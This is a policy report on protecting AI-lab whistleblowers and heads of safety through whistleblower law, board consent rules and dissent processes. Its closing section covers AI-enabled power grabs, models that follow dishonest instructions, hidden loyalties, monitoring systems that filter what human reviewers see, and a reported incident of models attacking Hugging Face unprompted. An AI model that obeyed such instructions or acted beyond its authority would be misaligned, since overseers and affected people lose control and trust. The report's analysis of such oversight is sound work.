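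These rates make the law look worse than it was, because Moberly didn't count settlements as wins, and employers have most reason to settle the strongest claims. Some of the people who lost must also have had weak cases. Courts have since become more generous to whistleblowers, as in the Supreme Court's 2024 decision for Trevor Murray. Still, Moberly's finding is a reason to worry about SB 53, because its narrow definition of a covered employee gives a company's lawyers a way to end a case early.

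The chance of winning can matter more to a potential whistleblower than the size of the award. Suppose retaliation would cost an engineer $1 million, and she would recover the full amount if she won in court. At Moberly's 6.5% win rate, her claim is worth $65,000 before legal costs. Doubling the award would raise that to $130,000. Raising her chance of winning to 50% instead would raise it to $500,000.

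A law can also help people who never go to court, by making employers afraid to punish them. Researchers can measure that effect from complaints, but not from lawsuits. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers complained more when unemployment benefits rose, which suggests that people are more willing to report problems when retaliation would cost them less. Those workers were reporting unsafe workplaces to an agency whose job was to inspect them. AI staff who want to report a danger that breaks no law often have no such agency.

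### Should whistleblowers get a reward?

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects if their information leads to more than $1 million in penalties. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward, but Legal 500 points out that the False Claims Act could already apply to some AI companies. For instance, an employee might use it if her company had lied to a federal agency about a model's safety to win a contract.

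A reward can compensate a whistleblower for a career that no court will restore. The best evidence in favour of rewards comes from health care, where fraud often involves government money and the False Claims Act applies. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain that gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, addresses this problem by comparing parts of the United States where court rulings had made False Claims Act rewards more or less attractive. It found that stronger incentives produced more lawsuits, and that a larger share of them ended in settlements. If rewards had mainly attracted worthless claims, that share should have fallen.

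British regulators came to the opposite conclusion in 2014. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority looked at the American programmes and advised against copying them, saying there was no evidence that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports, though this was before the study of the False Claims Act. They also worried that rewards would undermine companies' internal reporting channels and help only a few people. An employee who expects a share of the penalty might wait for a small problem to grow.

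Rewards are harder to apply to AI because they come out of penalties, and a dangerous but lawful test leads to no penalty. Even for illegal acts, the rewards may be too small. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a violation lasted 30 days and drew the maximum penalty, a reward at the same percentages would be $3 million to $9 million, enough to matter even to a well-paid researcher and perhaps enough to tempt someone to exaggerate.

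Legislators could avoid this by covering the whistleblower's losses instead of basing a reward on the penalty. A public fund could pay her salary and legal fees while an agency examined her warning, whether or not it found a violation. She would have little reason to wait for the problem to get worse, and the fund could also support reports of dangers that break no law. But someone would have to decide quickly which warnings were serious enough to fund.

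### What developers promise their own staff

Most employees raise a problem inside the company first, so the company's own rules often matter before any statute does. The largest developers operating in California must now give their risk staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, but their promises to everyone else vary.

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy offers all staff an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and confirms that they may report to government agencies. In its 2025 safety rules, Anthropic promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. It also ruled out any agreement that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, which goes further than a right to contact the government. Anthropic had admitted in July 2024 that some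 of its past severance agreements banned criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Google and Meta rely mainly on general codes of conduct, which promise anonymous reporting and no retaliation. These codes were written for problems such as bribery and harassment, so an employee who wants to warn about a model has to work out whether the code covers it. Under xAI's August 2025 risk framework, staff could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but the framework didn't describe an anonymous channel.

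OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI has signed its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, signs of a healthy safety culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not punishing those who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

Anonymity protects people less when only four of them know about a test, because a manager who receives an unsigned warning can question all four. A promise not to retaliate is also limited, because the company that makes it usually decides whether it has kept it. OpenAI had such a policy when it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026, and it maintains that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A developer could make its promise more credible by having someone outside management, such as an independent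 director with her own lawyer, review any dismissal of a person who recently reported a danger before it takes effect.

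## Which officers are legally hard to dismiss, and would the same rules suit AI developers?

Whistleblower laws mostly help people after they have lost their jobs, and the help can take years to arrive. Trevor Murray was facing a second trial 13 years after UBS dismissed him. Removal protection applies before a dismissal, by limiting who may dismiss an officer, for what reasons, or with what notice and disclosure. No frontier developer is known to protect its head of safety this way, but banks, auditors and other organisations have worked under such rules for years.

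### Consent from the board

EU law forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board directors who oversee management. The older rule, preserved in *Prudential Supervision*, covered only the head of risk. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) gave member countries until 10 January 2026 to extend it. The text published by the Council of the European Union gives the heads of compliance and internal audit the same protection and lets all three officers report directly to the supervising directors.

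Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024) notes that regulators can no longer let one person be both chair and chief executive of a bank. A chief executive who also chaired the board could preside over the vote on removing her own head of risk.

American rules for the largest national banks go further in some ways. Under guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive. Risk staff should also tell the board about any significant disagreement with the chief executive. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires a large bank holding company's chief risk officer to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. That rule also covers the officer's pay, but not dismissal.

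A consent rule stops a chief executive from dismissing a risk officer quickly and alone. She must first give her reasons to a committee, which can question the officer before deciding. How much this helps depends on who sits on the committee. Suppose that three of its five members must approve, and that each has a 20% chance of approving an unjustified dismissal, whatever the others do. The chief executive then succeeds about 6% of the time. If the members owe her their seats and the chance rises to 60%, she succeeds about 68% of the time.

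A chief executive can also get round the committee by making the officer miserable enough to resign, since a resignation needs nobody's approval. The EU rule is meant to prevent this by requiring that risk staff have enough authority, resources and access to the board, but people can easily disagree about how much is enough. The rule also protects only the heads of these departments, so a chief executive could leave the head of risk alone and dismiss the analysts who supply the bad news.

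There is little evidence that consent rules work. Ellul and Yerramilli's study found that banks with stronger risk management did better in the financial crisis, but it didn't test removal protection. According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades in 2012. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told senators that the London office behind the trades had misinformed senior management, and protecting an officer's job does little good if she never learns about the danger.

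In December 2025, the OCC (2025), a US bank regulator, proposed raising the threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The lower threshold was still in force in late August 2026. That month, the OCC and a second regulator, the FDIC, agreed to limit examiners' formal criticisms to breaches of law and practices that could cause material financial harm, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*. Examiners may therefore find it harder to object when a bank sidelines its risk officer but is not yet in financial danger.

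### Limits on the reasons for dismissal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal data lawfully. Article 38(3) bars the employer from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing this job, and from telling the officer how to do it.

This rule is weak because an employer can give another reason for the dismissal. Leistritz, a German company, appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer in February 2018. In July, it gave her notice, saying that it planned to outsource both her legal work and its data protection service. Article 38(3) might not have helped her unless she could show that the reorganisation was a pretext, because it only prohibits dismissing an officer for doing the job.

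German law gave her more protection. It lets an employer dismiss a data protection officer only for a cause serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after she leaves the role. The German courts held that a reorganisation wasn't such a cause. Leistritz appealed to the federal labour court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a country could go so far beyond the GDPR.

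In *Leistritz* (2022), the CJEU ruled that an EU country may protect data protection officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work, as long as employers can still dismiss an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't carry out the duties properly. The German labour court then ruled in the officer's favour.

The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) confirmed this and also dealt with conflicts of interest. X-FAB's data protection officer also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The company removed him from the data protection post in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection regulator, according to JD Supra's *CJEU Rules on Dismissal of DPOs*, and repeated the dismissal when the GDPR took effect. The CJEU held that a conflict can exist if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, because he would then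 be checking his own decisions. National courts must decide this case by case, according to Hunton's *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role*. The German court upheld the removal in June 2023.

Since a regulator asked for the removal, X-FAB probably wasn't using the conflict as a pretext. Another employer could create a pretext by giving a troublesome officer an incompatible second job and then removing her because of it. A rule against conflicts should therefore require the employer to take away the second job before it can remove the officer.

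Germany's approach makes it much harder to disguise a dismissal as a reorganisation. But it also puts economic pressure on employers to keep an officer for a long time, a disadvantage that some German legal scholars raised in the Leistritz dispute. Employers may respond by choosing someone who is unlikely to cause trouble.

Job security also doesn't guarantee influence. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported on a survey with more than 17,000 responses. It found that many data protection officers were well qualified, but some lacked the resources or independence they needed. The survey didn't compare protected officers with unprotected ones, so it can't show how much Article 38(3) helps them.

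### Publishing the reasons for a departure

Shareholders in a British company can remove its auditor before the auditor's term ends, but the auditor may first write to them in its own defence, and the company must normally circulate the letter. Under the Companies Act 2006, an auditor that leaves a listed company must also state its reasons. The company must send this statement to shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court will block the statement if the auditor is using it to spread defamatory material needlessly. The auditor also sends a copy to the public register of companies.

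In the United States, a listed company has four business days to report that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. It must describe the disagreement, publish any letter the director wrote about it, and give the director a chance to dispute the company's account. These duties apply only if one of the company's executives knows that the disagreement caused the resignation. A director who wants to avoid a public fight can cite "personal reasons" for leaving, and the company then has nothing more to report.

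Disclosure can have a strong effect even though it doesn't stop anyone from leaving. In October 2024, Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI. A similar American rule for auditors required the company to publish the circumstances of the resignation, including Ernst & Young's statement that it could no longer rely on what management told it. The shares lost about a third of their value on the day of the filing. The filing gave investors a prompt warning but didn't settle who was right, and a special committee of the board later said it had found no misconduct by management.

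Many warnings probably never reach these filings. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) found that companies performed worse and were more likely to correct their past accounts after independent directors left unexpectedly. Some of those directors may have seen trouble coming and left without saying so.

None of this covers a typical head of safety. A listed American company has to report the departure of certain top executives, such as the finance chief, but not the reason. It needn't report a head of safety's departure unless she is also one of its highest-paid executives. OpenAI hasn't yet listed its shares, so it doesn't have to report any of these departures.

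### An objection that managers must answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process protects a person's objection more than their job. An engineer who disagrees with a technical decision submits a written objection and can suggest one member of the three-person panel that investigates it. A senior manager then decides and has to explain why. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a surrogate can represent someone who wants to stay anonymous.

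Michael Peck, a former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. A panel disagreed, and the commission rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but his argument and the commission's answer became public, so other engineers could judge them.

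Such a record stops a leader from later claiming that nobody objected. It would also have made the officials who approved the Challenger launch more likely to learn that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it, provided the process allowed for a decision within hours. A leader can still give a poor answer to an objection and proceed, or choose panellists sympathetic to the leader's view.

People also have to dare to use the process. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept staff away from government dissent channels, and that some who used them faced retaliation even though it was formally banned. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints says it is "untested" whether existing law protects people who use these channels. The evidence that the channels improve decisions consists mainly of individual cases like Peck's.

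### Protecting a head of safety

A frontier developer could combine these rules. It could start by letting the chief executive recommend dismissing the head of safety, but requiring the consent of someone she doesn't control. The person suited to give that consent would differ by company.

| Developer | Who could approve the dismissal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Its members are part-time and depend on the company for information |
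| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, or directors it elected | The founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | A committee of Alphabet's independent directors | They oversee a huge company, of which DeepMind is a small part |
| Meta | A committee of independent directors | Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board |
| xAI | An outside body, such as a regulator | Elon Musk would have to agree to it, or a law would have to require it |

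Meta already has a rule like this for privacy. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a Federal Trade Commission case by agreeing to appoint privacy compliance officers whom only an independent committee of directors could remove. So a company with a controlling shareholder can operate under a consent rule, at least if a regulator insists. In 2023 the commission accused Meta of breaking the settlement, which Meta disputed. If the accusation was right, protecting the officers wasn't enough to make the company comply.

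The rule would also have to cover sidelining. The court in *Leistritz* read Article 38(3) as covering any decision that ends an officer's duties, puts her at a disadvantage or penalises her for doing her job. A developer's rule could use similar wording and list examples, such as cutting her staff or computing power, blocking her access to test results, and making her report to someone responsible for launches. The committee would also approve her successor, because otherwise the chief executive could accept a long fight over the dismissal and then appoint someone compliant.

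Committee members shouldn't demand proof of gross misconduct before they agree to a dismissal. Suppose the head of safety has approved two models that turned out to have serious flaws. The chief executive explains this in writing, the head of safety replies, and the committee asks an outside evaluator whether competent testing by her team would have caught the flaws. If so, the committee can approve her dismissal within weeks. Germany's stricter standard would suit AI developers poorly, because even a merely mediocre head of safety could miss something catastrophic.

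Sometimes a company can't wait weeks to act. If investigators suspect the head of safety of passing secrets to a foreign government, the company should be able to suspend her access immediately while keeping her on full pay. But a chief executive could abuse this power by suspending her the day before a launch. To prevent that, the committee could take over her sign-off during the suspension, and her access could return automatically after ten days unless the committee extended the suspension.

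The public would need to know less than the committee. A short notice could give the date of the officer's departure, who proposed it, whether the committee was unanimous, and whether she had an unresolved objection to a model's release. She could add a reply, after someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive had checked it for security risks. Outsiders would have learned something useful about OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 from such notices, without learning how Astra works.

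The committee would keep the full reasons and evidence. Homewood and colleagues describe ways to handle secrets in outside reviews that would also work here, including supervised reading rooms, background checks on reviewers, and separate versions of a report for different readers. Employees, for example, could read a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement.

All these rules together wouldn't have protected Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, because none of them was head of safety. Requiring a committee's consent to dismiss any of about 200 safety staff would be slow, and would involve directors in ordinary disputes about performance. A recorded-dissent process suits junior staff better, because the company would have a dated record of each person's objections, which a court could compare with the date and reasons for a dismissal.

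### Proposals and existing duties

Most proposals for AI developers would create new ways to object without making anyone harder to dismiss. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent process modelled on the nuclear regulator's, open to contractors as well as employees, and suggests that internal auditors serve as panellists. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* recommends that developers set up audit teams. Developers that do so could protect the chief auditor as the bank guidelines do, by requiring the board's audit committee to approve that person's appointment, removal and pay.

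Hastings-Woodhouse has a government project in mind. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might successfully claim the right to dismiss such a project's senior safety officials despite a law protecting them. The ruling concerns the president's power over government officials, so it shouldn't stop Congress from protecting a head of safety at a private company.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an independent safety officer. As one step toward meeting its duty to assign responsibility for risk, a developer can have a senior executive monitor how the company manages severe risks, provided that person doesn't also run research or product development. If OpenAI took this route, it would need someone other than Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. Under the code, developers should also give risk staff enough independence and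 resources, but the code doesn't limit who may dismiss them.

California's SB 53 doesn't limit this either, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to have no such rule. But developers could use SB 53 to bind themselves. It requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, and lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty if they don't follow it. If a company's framework said that the head of safety can't be dismissed without a committee's approval, breaking that promise could cost the company up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, and the company could change the framework before dismissing the officer. It would then have to publish the change and its justification within 30 days, so outsiders would learn that the protection had been removed.

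## Could AI systems replace the people whose cooperation a removal needs?

A rule that protects the head of safety's job may not protect her colleagues' power to support her. OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and the threat worked because nobody else could do their jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, warns that advanced AI could take this kind of power away from staff, soldiers and officials.

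The paper is mainly about someone seizing control of a country, but it names the heads of AI projects among the people most likely to try. Its argument has four steps when applied to an organisation.

1. Leaders depend on people who can refuse to help them.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work.
3. Developers could make such AI loyal to one person.
4. A leader with loyal AI could therefore dismiss everyone who objects and still be able to act.

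Leaders depend on large groups of people but can often manage without any particular person, as Richard Nixon did when two officials refused to dismiss Archibald Cox. AI would therefore add little to a chief executive's ability to remove one critic. It could matter more afterwards, when the critic's colleagues are deciding whether to leave in protest.

### How much of the work has moved to AI?

Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and says this is far beyond what AI could do in April 2025. Anthropic has since published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work AI does.

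Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

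In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where no human takes part. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, 26% of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached level 5.

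Anthropic produced these figures about itself in the months before a planned share offering. It calculated them from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

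METR, working inside Anthropic between August and October, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would "play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

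Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so the company's public statements haven't always exaggerated it.

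Staff estimates are much higher than METR's, but they measure individual productivity. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff thought the company's best model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of a newer internal model estimated about 12 times as much. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys for its sample size and framing.

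Even if the estimates are too high, they show how AI could help a leader well before AI can run a company. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. If AI made each person four times as productive, about 190 loyal employees could match the output of 770 people working without it. If it made them 12 times as productive, about 64 could. So a leader might need to keep the support of far fewer people. But competitors would have AI too, and might hire the people who left, so matching the company's old output might not be enough to keep up.

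### Why writing code isn't a veto

Suppose AI writes 99% of the code for a new model, and the company's rules require a safety committee to approve its release. The committee can still stop the release, because the rules give it that power no matter who wrote the code.

Anthropic's staff also still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. To test Claude's judgement, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

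Human supervisors can lose influence even if they keep their formal powers, because there is too much to supervise. Anthropic says that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. According to Raj, one monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week and passed about 50 of them to people. Human reviewers can object only to what the system passes on, so whoever controls that selection can affect which problems people hear about.

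AI would affect some of the people a leader needs much more than others.

| Whose cooperation the leader needs | What AI could change | What could still stop or delay the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who vote on a dismissal | Very little | Company law and the company's rules, which give the votes to people |
| Lawyers and personnel staff | AI could draft the documents | Not much, since one refusal seldom stops a dismissal anyway |
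| A successor who approves releases | AI could run the tests, so a less expert person could take the job | A rule that someone independent must choose the successor |
| Colleagues who might leave | The leader would need fewer of them | Work that AI can't do, and competitors who would hire them |
| Investors, suppliers and governments | Little at first | The company's need for money, chips and permits |

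Colleagues' leverage from threatening to quit is the most vulnerable to AI, and in 2023 it mattered more than the directors' votes. If AI weakens that leverage, critics will depend more on formal rules, such as a committee's right to refuse a dismissal. Staff have more power to demand those rules now than they will once the company can replace them with AI.

### Would AI comply more readily than people?

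Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, because developers will face pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. But leaders have an interest in obedient systems, and a crisis could give them an excuse to skip safeguards. It is also hard to specify what AI should do when the law, its instructions and ethics conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds AI to replace senior engineers. Some staff want the AI to refuse unethical requests, but managers argue that this would harm productivity, so the AI follows any legal instruction.

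The best-known experiments on this question are 13 studies that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants in total. In most of them, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves. Among those who instead had a machine report it and chose how far the machine should favour profit over accuracy, only 12–16% were honest, perhaps because they could get it to cheat without telling it to lie.

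The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model to carry out. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the models usually complied, while the people usually didn't. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes the models as "substantially more willing" than people to carry out fully unethical instructions.

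This supports Forethought's concern, but reporting dice rolls is very different from helping to push out a safety officer. The human agents were strangers to the person instructing them and had no career to lose. Employees who could lose their salaries might comply more often, so the gap between people and machines could be smaller inside a company. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by late-2026 standards, and developers have changed how they train models to refuse. Only repeating the experiment on current models could show whether the gap remains. Even with the older models, an explicit instruction not to cheat reduced compliance, though it usually didn't eliminate it.

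A model that will cheat for anyone is compliant but not loyal, so it would help a dissenter as readily as a chief executive. Leaders also can't count on AI to do only what they want, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

Replacing many people with one model also makes the decisions less independent. Nixon got his signature because the third official complied after the first two, including Elliot Richardson, had refused. Three copies of one model, given the same order and the same facts, would probably all refuse or all comply. A leader then couldn't get around a refusal by asking another copy, but if the first copy complied, none of the others would refuse.

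### Rules that tell a model to refuse

Some developers publish rules that tell their models not to help anyone seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave, answers Forethought's argument most directly. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people seizing power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands". Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. The constitution suggests judging legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy. It also absolutely forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces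 or the economy.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is less specific about seizures of power. Its 2025 version says people should remain in control of how AI is used and prohibits using OpenAI's models to erode participation in civic life.

These rules might do little for a dismissed safety officer. Suppose a chief executive asks Claude to draft a letter ending the head of safety's contract. Companies lawfully end contracts every day, so Claude would probably help. It should refuse to invent evidence of misconduct, but a leader who gives no reason for the dismissal doesn't need such evidence. It would also be hard for the model to recognise a seizure of power if a leader removed critics one at a time and each request reached it separately. Forethought therefore suggests that developers log how people use their models and look for patterns across many sessions. The constitution also applies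 only to Anthropic's general-purpose models, and doesn't fully cover some specialised ones.

Another proposal is to train AI to obey the law even when its user doesn't want it to. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), and it is one of Forethought's main recommendations. But dismissing a critic is often legal in the United States, so such AI would assist with many of the removals that worry safety staff. The law can also be unclear when the order arrives. A judge took eight months to rule on Donald Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general. An AI system ordered to send the dismissal emails would have had to decide the same question in one evening, perhaps after reading only the White House's side.

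Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could falsely accuse people. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. If AI had wrongly reported someone in one of every million decisions, there would have been more than 1,000 false reports that month. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now, partly because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. Claude may still raise concerns openly or decline to continue. As a compromise, AI could send reports to a named body, such as a board's safety committee, whose staff could check them before acting.

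### Who can change the rules?

Whoever trains a model can usually change what it refuses to do. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives reasons to adopt them anyway. Some safeguards, such as a contract between a developer and a government, depend on more than one party. Others are easier to defend if they impose little burden and people already understand why they exist. Some leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so even a removable safeguard could prevent an attempt.

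That last reason is weaker for removing critics than for a coup. Few chief executives plan a coup, but many would like fewer objections to a launch, and each new model gives them an opportunity to remove the people who object.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing by the company, but it shouldn't deceive Anthropic or resist retraining. There is good reason for these limits, since a model that resisted every change to its values would be dangerous if those values were wrong. But they leave people to decide whether a change in the rules is legitimate.

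For now, changing a model's rules normally takes the cooperation of several employees, any of whom could object or report it. This protection would weaken if AI took over the training as well, because a chief executive might then not need anyone else's cooperation. Forethought recommends dividing model development between separate human teams even after AI can do all of it. It also recommends that several people review the code and that outside auditors check models for hidden loyalties.

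A developer could make its model's rules on concentrating power one of the matters that need a safety committee's consent. The chief executive would then have to explain any change in those rules to people she can't dismiss. If the committee had its own technical staff, it could also check that the company had trained the model on the approved rules.
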